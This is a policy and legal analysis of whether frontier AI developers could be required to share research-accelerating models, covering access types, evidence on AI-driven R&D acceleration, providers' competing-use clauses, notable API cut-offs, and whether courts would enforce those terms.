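# Whether frontier AI developers could be compelled to share models that speed up other organisations' AI work

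## What could be shared, with whom, and how strong a duty could be

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The leading ones now use their own models for AI research, such as writing training code and analysing experiments. A research-accelerating model is one that materially speeds up the building of further models, so its owner can both sell it and use it to make the next product. An access duty is any legal or contractual duty to let others use a model, or to hand over the files or know-how behind it.

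In June 2026 the American company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. *A Fable about the future of power*, published by Transformer, reports that Anthropic's researchers were using Fable and a less restricted sibling, Claude Mythos 5, to automate much of their work on the next models. Outsiders who paid for Fable could not do the same, because Anthropic had built in limits on frontier AI development. It first hid these limits from users, then agreed to make them visible (Fortune, 2026). An outside group estimated that by November Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier (AP, 2026). A rival laboratory, a university group or a government might each want what Anthropic's staff have. Whether any of them could get it by law depends mainly on what they want, who they are, and whether Anthropic has supplied it before.

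### How a model is made, kept and sold

A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model and alter it. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, the weights start at more or less random values. The model repeatedly predicts text while a training program adjusts the weights to reduce its errors. Further training on examples and feedback, called post-training, turns the model into an assistant that follows instructions. Anthropic trained Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on a proprietary mix of public internet pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models.

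*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a policy paper from Vanderbilt University, divides the market by whether developers publish the file containing a model's weights. Developers of open-weight models publish it, and users can generally modify the model and run it themselves, though some licences attach conditions. Developers of closed-weight models keep the file private, so customers need a continuing relationship with the supplier. Anthropic's Claude models, Google's Gemini models and most of OpenAI's models are closed.

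Customers use a closed model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's computers. The provider usually charges by the token, a unit of text somewhat shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. At those rates, having the model read ten million tokens of code and write one million in reply costs $120.

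Access is easy to limit because every request passes through machines that the provider controls. The provider can reject a customer's credentials, slow the service down or retire a model. It can also sort requests by task. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with classifiers, automatic filters that flag requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or frontier AI development. They also flag attempts at distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to pass on some of its abilities. In Anthropic's own apps, a flagged request goes to an older, weaker model and the user sees a notice. The API by default refuses the request and returns a coded reason. At launch, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that under 5% of sessions triggered the safeguards and that some of the flagged requests would be harmless.

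All of this can change after the sale. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* announced more help for healthcare professionals, though requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design would still go to a weaker model. Access to whole models can also stop. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a start-up whose coding tool relied on Claude, five days' notice that it would lose direct access to several models, after press reports that OpenAI, Anthropic's chief competitor, had agreed to buy Windsurf. Governments can interrupt access too. Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records that access to both models stopped on June 12, 2026, three days after launch, because of a US export-control directive. Anthropic later restored Fable 5, according to its *Claude Fable 5.2* product page.

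A developer's own staff use its models under different conditions from outside customers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making an AI system available only to the organisation that developed it. The term is also useful for a developer's own use of a model when the same weights serve customers, as Fable's do. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that employees often use "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that a company can let an internal system read its private code, write experimental code and start training runs. An outside customer gets a metered and logged connection with narrow permissions.

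Staff also get the model sooner. METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests frontier models, dated its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 to September 23, 2026, and Anthropic released the model on November 9. A working version therefore existed at least 47 days before customers could buy the finished one. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), only a handful of organisations could use the first Mythos-class model initially, and a public version followed less than three months later. Stix and colleagues expect that some future systems may never be released, because a company that automates its own research gets further ahead of its competitors and has a reason to sell less.

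### Four things that could be shared

API customers already buy metered use. The recipient can build products on the model and use it for its own code and experiments, as far as the provider's filters allow. It never holds the weights, and if the provider ends the service, it must find another supplier or do without. The provider gives up computing capacity but is paid for it, and runs some risk of distillation, since a customer can collect outputs in bulk. The provider keeps the logs and can still set the price or end the service.

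A developer could allow unrestricted use for AI research tasks over the same connection by turning off some of its filters. Anthropic describes its filters for AI development as narrow, and gives as examples building pretraining pipelines, building the infrastructure that spreads training over many machines, and designing AI chips. Those are the tasks a rival would most want done. Turning the filters off seems to require little new engineering, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 already share the same weights under different safeguards. The developer would lose part of its lead, and the size of the loss would depend on how much the model speeds up research. It would still see the requests and could still withdraw the service. The recipient would also have less to work with than the developer's own staff, because an API connection does not include the company's codebase, its record of past experiments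 or its computers.

A recipient of a model's weights can run the model on its own machines without metering, train it further on its own data, and remove whatever restraints the developer trained into it. The developer's filters apply only if the recipient chooses to run them. The developer can no longer see how the model is used and, in practice, cannot recall it, because a contract can require deletion but the developer cannot check from outside whether the file has been copied. A transfer also increases the risk of theft, since each lawful recipient would be another place from which someone could steal the file. Anthropic's account of Mythos 5 treats theft of the weights as one way in which a well-resourced state could reach the model's biological capabilities without safeguards, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security separately among the company's protections. A confidential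 transfer to one recipient still exposes the weights much less than publication does.

Research methods are know-how, such as how to choose and clean data, which experiments failed, and which settings keep a large training run stable. A recipient would have to pay for its own training run to get a working model from them. But methods may stay useful longer than a copy of the weights, because they carry over, at least partly, to the next model. The owner also cannot take them back from people who have learned them. Anthropic guards this material even after showing it to an outsider. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that the company redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers had found most informative, on the ground that it "could accelerate other AI developers".

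A duty to share a model's weights, its training methods or access to its API does not by itself require the developer to share the others. A laboratory with a rival's weights may be unable to reproduce the training that produced them, and one with unrestricted API access may learn very little about the weights or the training.

### The possible recipients

Rival developers have the most to gain from a research-accelerating model, and the owner has the clearest commercial reason to refuse them. Anthropic also gives a safety reason for refusing, which is that sharing might speed up developers who build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Rivals can also use a model indirectly, as customers of the owner's customers. Ramzanali and Rajan cite press reports from January 2026 that Anthropic had curtailed the use of its models by xAI, a competing developer, through Cursor, an independent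 coding tool.

Companies building applications mostly need metered use at a steady price, with some assurance that it will continue. But the supplier may sell a competing application, as Anthropic does with its coding tool Claude Code, and an application company can suddenly count as a rival if another AI developer plans to buy it. Windsurf, an application company, did not train a frontier model to compete with Claude. After its sale to OpenAI was reported, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said publicly that it would be odd for Anthropic to be selling Claude to OpenAI. (The sale never closed, and another company bought Windsurf.) Any duty owed to application companies but not to rivals would need a rule for such cases.

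Researchers outside the industry want different kinds of access. A group that studies how a model behaves may need only API access, perhaps before release and with the safeguards off. METR tested Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, with API access and Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and in an interview. Its later 11-week study of research speed at Anthropic went much further into company data and included about 15 staff interviews, but Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR still had no unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models. Academic groups that study training itself are in a more awkward position because their requests to a model can look just like a competitor's. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports fears that Fable's limits would hinder academic research.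 Anthropic replied that the filters should not affect the vast majority of AI research.

One way to tell such applicants apart is trusted access, which gives vetted users abilities withheld from the general public. Anthropic already runs verification programmes through which cybersecurity and biomedical research organisations can apply for Mythos. Neither programme covers a laboratory that wants help with pretraining, but they show that a provider can sort recipients by identity and purpose while selling the same underlying model.

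Governments may want to inspect a model as well as use it, and inspection requires different material. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would let regulators request code, data and weights. Kwon and Casper find that its enforcement provisions apply only once a developer releases a system externally, and that officials would already have to know which company to ask. Regulators could inspect this material while keeping it secret from everyone else, so competitors would not benefit unless legislators added a power to pass it on.

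### Three strengths of duty

The weakest duty would forbid a provider from cutting off an existing customer. The provider would have to keep supplying the same models at the same prices, or at least give reasonable notice before stopping. Past dealings would set these terms, so a court or regulator would have little to design. Such a duty would have helped Windsurf in June 2025. It would not help new customers, or entitle existing ones to a stronger model than they already had.

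A nondiscrimination rule, which requires a provider to treat customers alike, goes further because a newcomer can point to the terms that others get. Ramzanali and Rajan have drafted a sample statute with such a rule, aimed at providers that already sell access to outsiders. It would forbid unjust or unreasonable discrimination between "similarly situated" customers in price, speed, reliability and the model versions on offer, among other things. A provider can comply by restricting all customers equally, for example by barring every outside customer from using Fable to build a pretraining pipeline.

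The result changes if the comparison includes the provider's own use. Ramzanali and Rajan state their principle broadly enough to cover that use, but the operative words of their sample text protect customers, including customers that the provider owns. Research staff inside the company are not obviously customers. If the rule covers the provider's own use, a rival that could show it was similarly situated could argue for the same use of a model that Anthropic's researchers have. If the rule covers only customers, internal deployment falls outside it.

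A duty to supply something never offered before is the strongest of the three. It is also the hardest to specify, because there is no earlier contract to continue and no other customer's terms to copy. Whoever imposes the duty has to decide what the product is, what it costs, who qualifies and what security the recipient must maintain. Anthropic publishes a price for a million tokens, but no price list exists for its weights or training methods. If a developer used its best model only internally, neither of the milder duties would apply to that model, because it would have no customers.

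Whether a developer has already offered something can be disputed. On September 23 nobody could buy Mythos 5.2, though METR had used a version of it over an API without paying. Use of Fable for unrestricted AI research is a harder case, because Anthropic already sells access to the same weights over the same connection. A rival would say that it was asking for an existing product without an unjustified restriction. Anthropic could reply that it has never put on the market a model that will help build its own competitor.

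## How much a model speeds up its maker's research

An access duty would matter most if a research-accelerating model gave its owner an edge that rivals could not get any other way. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent, roughly twofold acceleration to AI, but the estimate compares Anthropic with its own past, not with a rival using the next-best model. Nearly all the evidence comes from the developers' own records. Much of it measures how much code staff produce or how many experiments they run, and either can grow much faster than the models improve.

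### Code and experiments

Infobae, a news site, reported two figures from Anthropic's October 2026 securities filing: Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Both figures count code regardless of its usefulness. Engineers with an AI agent can request dashboards and side tools that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, and the agent may also use more lines for the same task. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites an early 2025 trial in which developers added between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI.

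In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. It describes how people and software divide the work, and Claude's share could rise without any project finishing sooner. An internal experiment came closer to measuring research judgement. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Anthropic tested whether Claude could pick a better next step than a human researcher at difficult points in real sessions. Claude's score rose from 51% in November 2025 to 64% in April 2026.

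OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on November 18, estimates that in October the company's agents finished, without human help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate for tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

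OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), an earlier post in the same series, describes how the company made such estimates in September. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Leaving these out probably favours the agents, which tend to do better on work with a clear right answer. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed a human to intervene at least once. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning.

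The September post also reports that each researcher who ran experiments was running more of them in August than at any time since January 2025, when OpenAI began counting. But OpenAI's computing power also grew substantially over that period, so the agents cannot account for the whole increase.

Running agents at this rate is expensive. The median OpenAI researcher used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, puts the heaviest users' daily use at up to $23,000. A rival paying those prices would spend $240,000 a day if each of its 100 researchers matched the October median.

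When staff are asked how much faster they work with AI, they give high estimates that are hard to trust. In Anthropic's own survey in March 2026, the median answer was four times. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asks what the question was and how long people spent answering it. Such estimates are suspect because developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had sped them up by about 20% when it had slowed them down by about 20%. Models have improved a great deal since then, but when METR (2026) repeated the experiment, some developers held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so the new estimate of the speedup is probably too low. METR's May 2026 survey separated speed from value, because people also use AI for extra tasks that were not worth doing before.

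### How computing power limits the gain

Kwa's calculation shows how a large increase in code can produce only a modest increase in overall progress. It starts from an earlier Anthropic figure that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024.

Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and AI does nothing for the other half, such as thinking, reading results and writing. A standard economic formula for combining two inputs (the Cobb-Douglas production function) then raises the increase in code to the power of one half:

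researcher output = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.83

Researchers also need computers to run their experiments. Kwa borrows a rough estimate from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that gives labour a weight of 0.55 and computing power a weight of 0.45. If the supply of computing power stays the same, then:

overall pace = 2.83^0.55 × 1^0.45 ≈ 1.77

Writing eight times as much code speeds up progress by 77%. Doubling the overall pace would require either making each researcher 3.5 times as productive or adding computers.

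If a rival had equally good staff, a third of Anthropic's computing power, and access to the model on the same terms as Anthropic's own researchers, the same formula would put its pace at 1.77 × (1/3)^0.45, or about 1.08 times Anthropic's pace before AI help. The model would speed up the rival's research by the same percentage as Anthropic's, but the rival's smaller supply of computing power would cancel nearly all of the gain.

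Not all of Kwa's colleagues accept these assumptions, and the result is sensitive to the quality of the code. If AI-written code is 1.83 times as wordy as human code, the eightfold increase shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and researcher output roughly doubles. The problem is clearer with the filing's 45-fold figure, for which the same formula gives an overall pace of about 2.8 times, near the top of the range of outside estimates. The newer count may well include a lot of code that adds little to research, or Anthropic may have defined it differently.

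Some evidence from OpenAI suggests that computing power is scarce there. In August the company moved its Astra models into more secure research environments, after early signs that they might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%. Staff evidently had other experiments waiting, because they put enough chips to work on other models to offset about 85% of the drop. According to The Decoder, computing power limits the pace even in Anthropic's most extreme scenario, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same.

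### Whether the models are improving faster

METR looked instead at how fast finished models improved. It used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score, and compared growth since October 2025 with growth from March 2024 until then. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the newer rate was 1.9 times the older one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

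The estimate dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. The figure applies to well-specified tasks, and Lorica cautions that it may not carry over to messier work.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, that would mean AI alone has raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. This is close to Kwa's 1.77, though both estimates start from Anthropic's data and the agreement may be a coincidence. METR's researchers saw no bottleneck that would obviously stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

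Anthropic's assessments have moved in the same direction. In April 2026 it said AI was well short of doubling its progress. In August, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), it said its research was significantly faster but still not twice as fast. By early November it had said in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that progress must be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that automation must be a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold.

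An outsider cannot check much of this, because Anthropic supplied the scores and redacted the key evidence. Public models are easier to examine. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested them on skills relevant to AI research. They found that these skills are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Such tests show what a model can do, but not how much it speeds up a company's work.

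### OpenAI's loss record

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) includes OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a kind of data that developers usually keep private. Loss is the average penalty for giving a low probability to the token that came next, so a lower figure means better prediction. OpenAI measured its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data.

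*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) plots the 13 models in the record by release date and fits two straight lines. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which predict loss from the resources used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

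The lines show when the change came, but not why. One possible cause is that AI agents are doing more of the research. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong, proposes a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, solved the problem around March 2026, and then benefited from two years of human research at once. If gw is right, the steep fall should level off once OpenAI has used up that backlog, whereas continuing help from improving models should keep it going.

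The measurement also has problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the sample of code is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models split text into tokens. The chart also shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. Most of the progress in those years came from post-training, which pretraining loss doesn't measure. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index.

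A sevenfold change in how fast loss falls does not mean sevenfold faster progress, and two broader capability indices show no comparable break in OpenAI's trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR suggested on December 5, only as a hypothesis, that models may differ in how well they use additional output. Capabilities can also improve faster without automated research. Epoch AI, a research group, found an earlier acceleration in three of four capability measures, at about the time developers began training models to reason at length before answering.

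### How long an edge lasts

A developer's head start runs from the day its staff get a working version of the model until rivals can use something as good. For Mythos 5.2, the head start over the public was at least 47 days. If Anthropic worked at double the ordinary pace for that time, it would gain 47 days of ordinary progress on a rival that did not speed up. It would gain less on a rival with a good model of its own. The advantage continues after release if the public version refuses the tasks that matter most, as Fable does for frontier AI development. The developer may also have a better model by then. When OpenAI published its loss record on November 22, only days after releasing GPT-6.2, the chart already included an internal model ahead of it.

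A rival that is refused a closed model can use an open-weight one instead, which roughly limits how long a refusal can matter. The best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the best closed models by some months. On Epoch AI's capability index, the top score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to about 159 for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026, a little over a point a month. At that rate, a laboratory whose best available model was six months behind would be using one about seven points weaker. The lag in research ability may be longer than the lag on general tests, particularly if the leading company holds back its strongest model.

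The price of a given level of AI ability is falling quickly. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a fixed test score falls about 13-fold a year. Two months later, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task. Competition and cheaper hardware account for some of this decline. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to exclude both and estimated the gain from better algorithms alone at about threefold a year.

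*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves every six to eight months. At that rate, a rival with a quarter of the leader's training compute could train its own equivalent of today's best model 12 to 16 months from now. It would also need to know the improved methods, many of which companies keep secret.

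Rivals can therefore match any particular model fairly soon, but its owner may have moved further ahead by then. If exclusive access leaves rivals steadily further behind, their lag, measured in months on the same tests, should grow over several generations of models. The comparison would need to be between developers with similar computing power, since a company with fewer chips would fall behind anyway.

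*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4, includes Anthropic's loss curve, so two leading developers have now released this kind of data. Their curves are hard to compare directly because different training data and different ways of splitting text produce different scores. Agreed tests on the same unseen material would make comparison easier.

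A developer could better measure what exclusive use of its newest model adds by giving that model to some research teams, chosen at random, while the others kept the previous one. An access duty would give a rival the same benefit. For now, the best-documented rival is OpenAI, whose agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months using the company's own models. A refusal by Anthropic to share its model would probably slow OpenAI's research only a little. It could slow down a developer with plenty of computers and no comparable model much more, but nobody has published figures like OpenAI's for such a company.

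## What providers' terms forbid and how they enforce them

The leading developers sell access to almost anyone who accepts their standard terms. Those terms include competing-use clauses, which forbid customers from using a model or its outputs to build a rival product or model. These clauses are therefore usually the first obstacle for a laboratory that wants to use a competitor's model in its own research. How serious an obstacle they are depends on their wording, which differs between companies and between their business and consumer terms.

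### Competing models and competing products

Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*, effective March 23, 2026, forbid business developers from using the services "to develop models that compete with the Services" or trying to extract the underlying weights. The first ban covers only models, so a company that builds an application to rival one of Google's, but trains no model of its own, does not break it. xAI, which makes the Grok models, also bars its customers from using them to develop competing models.

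In the May 2025 version of its business agreement, OpenAI forbade customers to use output to develop AI models that compete with its products and services. Customers could still use output to train models that mainly sort or classify data, provided they did not distribute or sell them, and to customise the models that OpenAI offers for further training. A newer version took effect on January 1, 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which apply to individuals and took effect the same day, keep the ban on using output to develop competing models. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on November 13, override its other agreements where they conflict but add no rule on competing use.

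Anthropic's ban is the widest of the three for business customers. Its *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid customers from using Claude "to build a competing product or service", which includes training competing models, or helping anyone else do so. Taken literally, the clause covers many of Anthropic's own customers, because they sell coding tools and so does Anthropic. It covers more of them as Anthropic enters new markets. For example, a start-up selling security software could become a competitor when Anthropic launches a security product, even if the start-up's own business hasn't changed. Anthropic can approve exceptions, so in practice it decides which competitors may use Claude.

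The table applies the three business clauses to some common uses.

| Use | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025) | Google (March 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rival trains its general-purpose model on the outputs | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| A rival has the model write or debug code for its own training runs | Forbidden | Forbidden, because the code is an output | Forbidden |
| A customer builds a competing application but trains no model | Forbidden unless approved | Not covered | Not covered |
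| A customer trains an in-house text classifier on the outputs | Allowed if it does not compete | Allowed | Allowed if it does not compete |

The second row matters most for a research-accelerating model. A rival can break all three clauses by letting its engineers work with the model as they would with a colleague, even if it copies nothing from the model. The clauses also set no minimum amount of help, so as worded they treat an engineer who asks about one error message in a pretraining program the same as one who hands over the whole program.

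Anthropic's help page *Can I use my Outputs to train an AI model?* gives two reasons for the company's rule on training. Anthropic argues that models trained on Claude's outputs would lack its safety measures, and that it could not monitor how people used them. It also objects to customers using its investment to build direct competitors. The first reason is about distillation, and has much less force against a rival that uses Claude to fix its software, since the rival's model would learn from other data and have whatever safeguards the rival chose to build. The second reason applies to both cases.

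The same help page shows how hard it is to separate permitted training from prohibited training. Anthropic lets customers train tools that summarise text, detect anomalies or judge whether a review is favourable, but not general-purpose chatbots or models for open-ended writing. Yet it also prohibits "using Outputs as training targets", which is the usual way to train a classifier on Claude's labels. This prohibition probably applies only to competing models. A cautious customer would ask for written permission, which the page requires for model training in general before it lists the exceptions.

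Providers restrict individuals more than businesses. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (effective October 8, 2025) forbid developing anything that competes with Anthropic's own offerings, including developing or training "any artificial intelligence or machine learning algorithms or models". This could ban training any model, or only competing ones. Google's general consumer terms are clearer and, as ConductAtlas summarised them in July 2026, prohibit using AI-generated content to train or develop third-party machine learning models, whether or not those models compete with Google's. Google's undated terms for its generative AI services go further and forbid using the services to develop "machine learning models or related technology". OpenAI's consumer terms have no exception for classifiers and also forbid users to collect output automatically. A student training a small model for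 a course could therefore break a consumer contract by doing something the same company would allow a paying business to do.

### Notice and remedies

These terms give nobody a right to become a customer. An accepted customer may use the service while the contract lasts, but the provider can usually end the contract.

Anthropic can terminate a standard business contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. To terminate for a material breach, it must describe the breach and give the customer 30 days to fix it. But it can suspend access immediately if it reasonably believes that a customer is breaking the competing-use clause. It need only make reasonable efforts to give written notice of the suspension, and it accepts no liability for any resulting losses. A customer may therefore have no access during the 30 days it is given to fix the breach.

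OpenAI's May 2025 agreement gave business customers somewhat more security. Contracts ran for a fixed term, and apart from a few special cases, such as insolvency, OpenAI could end one early only for a material breach that the customer had failed to fix within 30 days. OpenAI could also suspend a customer for a violation, but it promised to help restore service promptly once the customer had resolved it. Customers had no guarantee of keeping a particular model, but if an update materially reduced what the service could do, their remedy was to end the contract.

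Google's Gemini API terms give the company a similar power. According to an extract ConductAtlas recorded in May 2026, Google may stop serving customers who don't comply with its policies, or while it investigates suspected misconduct. If Google discontinues a service, it promises reasonable advance notice where possible.

Consumers have even less protection. Anthropic can close an individual's account without notice if it believes the user has broken its terms, and it then keeps the subscription fee. OpenAI lets users appeal through its support team if they think it has made a mistake.

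If Anthropic wrongly cuts off a business customer, the two sides must first spend up to 45 days trying to settle the dispute informally. If that fails, a single arbitrator decides it, in Dublin for European customers and in San Francisco for everyone else. The informal stage alone can last longer than the notice Anthropic must give to end the contract lawfully.

Anthropic also caps damages at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, and excludes lost profits and the cost of finding a replacement. A company that paid $2 million for Claude in that period and lost $10 million of business could recover at most $2 million, and probably much less, because the lost business would not count. If the arbitrator treated the cut-off as a permitted suspension, the company might get nothing. Customers can still ask for an injunction, an order to do something or stop doing it, but a tribunal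 would have little reason to order supply for longer than the 30 days after which Anthropic could stop anyway.

Providers can also change their terms. Anthropic can change its business terms on 30 days' notice, though not retroactively. Most later changes to OpenAI's terms did not apply to orders that both sides had already signed, so a large customer with a signed order was better protected from changes than one that had accepted the terms on a web page.

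### Three cut-offs

Anthropic made all three of the best-known cut-offs. The first, in June 2025, affected Windsurf, the coding start-up that OpenAI had reportedly agreed to buy. Anthropic had not given Windsurf direct access to the Claude 4 models when it launched them in May. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had wanted to pay for the full capacity.

Anthropic did not accuse Windsurf of breaking its terms. Kaplan said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI, and Anthropic also said it was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting partners. Windsurf bought what capacity it could from other companies that host Claude, removed Claude from its free plan, and promoted Google's Gemini at a discount. It regained direct access to Claude after Cognition, another AI coding company, bought it in July. Its product was much the same before and after, which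 suggests that Anthropic cared more about who would own Windsurf than about what it was building.

Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice, less than the 30 days its current standard terms require for an ordinary termination. That does not show a breach of contract, because a customer of Windsurf's size may have negotiated its own agreement, and reducing capacity is different from ending a contract.

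In the second cut-off, Anthropic directly revoked OpenAI's access to the Claude API, *Wired* reported in early August 2025. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing Claude with its own models on coding, writing and safety. Anthropic objected that OpenAI's technical staff had also been using Anthropic's coding tools ahead of the launch of GPT-5, which it called a direct violation of its terms. OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems was standard in the industry, and that its own API remained open to Anthropic.

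Anthropic said it would still give OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. This distinguishes measuring a rival's model from using it to build a competing model, which the competing-use clause does not spell out. The distinction may also be hard to apply, because a laboratory that learns from a comparison where its own model is weak will naturally use the result to improve it. OpenAI launched GPT-5 about a week after the report, so losing access to Claude did not delay that release, though most of the work was presumably finished by then.

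In January 2026 Claude models stopped responding to xAI engineers who had been using them through the coding tool Cursor. According to press reports, xAI's co-founder Tony Wu told staff that Cursor had described this as a new Anthropic policy for major competitors. Wu expected productivity to fall, but also saw a reason for xAI to develop its own coding models.

Anthropic's standard terms show how a provider can restrict a company with which it has no contract. A customer's own users must follow the same restrictions as the customer, and Anthropic forbids customers to support anyone else's attempt to build a competing product. An intermediary that kept serving a known rival would therefore risk losing its own access. An access duty that covered only direct customers would not have helped xAI unless Cursor also had the right to supply whomever it chose.

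### Whether a court would enforce the clauses

Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2025) that many of these terms would be hard to enforce. When they wrote, developers had suspended some accounts, but none had sued for damages or an injunction over a breach.

Henderson and Lemley start with copyright. A software company normally owns the copyright in the programs it licenses, so it can sue anyone who copies them outside the licence, including people who never agreed to it. They think model weights and outputs mostly fall outside copyright, because American law requires a human author and an automatic process produces both. If nobody owns a copyright in an answer from Claude, Anthropic has no copyright to license when it sets conditions on reusing that answer.

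OpenAI also assigns to its users any rights it may have in their output. Anthropic does the same for business customers, but only "subject to Customer's compliance" with its terms. Anthropic might therefore argue that a customer who trained a rival model never acquired the rights, but this would help only if a court found that such rights existed.

A provider could instead sue for breach of contract, but Henderson and Lemley see a second obstacle, pre-emption. The federal Copyright Act displaces state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and courts disagree about when this rule applies to contract claims. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a licence that restricted the use of telephone listings, although nobody could own a copyright in the listings themselves. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), another appeals court held that copyright law displaced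 a claim by the lyrics website Genius that Google had breached the site's terms of use by displaying its transcriptions.

How this applies may depend on what the customer did. A ban on training with outputs the customer already owns looks much like a private copyright. A ban on using the service to debug a competitor's code looks more like an ordinary condition on a service, because it restricts what the provider's computers do for the customer. On that view, the rule against research help is easier to defend than the rule against distillation.

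Contracts also bind only the people who make them. If one customer publishes a million of Claude's answers and a laboratory that never signed up trains on them, Anthropic may have a claim against the customer but probably none in contract against the laboratory. Henderson and Lemley find that the federal laws against computer intrusion and breaking digital locks give providers limited help. A provider would have a better case against someone who opened false accounts after it had closed their real one.

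They expect clauses that restrict competition to be less enforceable than clauses against harmful use. California law governs the standard contracts that Anthropic and OpenAI make with customers outside Europe, and section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids many agreements that stop someone from carrying on a lawful business. The section does not settle whether these clauses are enforceable, because the California Supreme Court held in *Ixchel Pharma v. Biogen* (2020) that courts should judge such restraints between businesses by their effect on competition. A provider could point out that its customers remain free to build rival models without its help.

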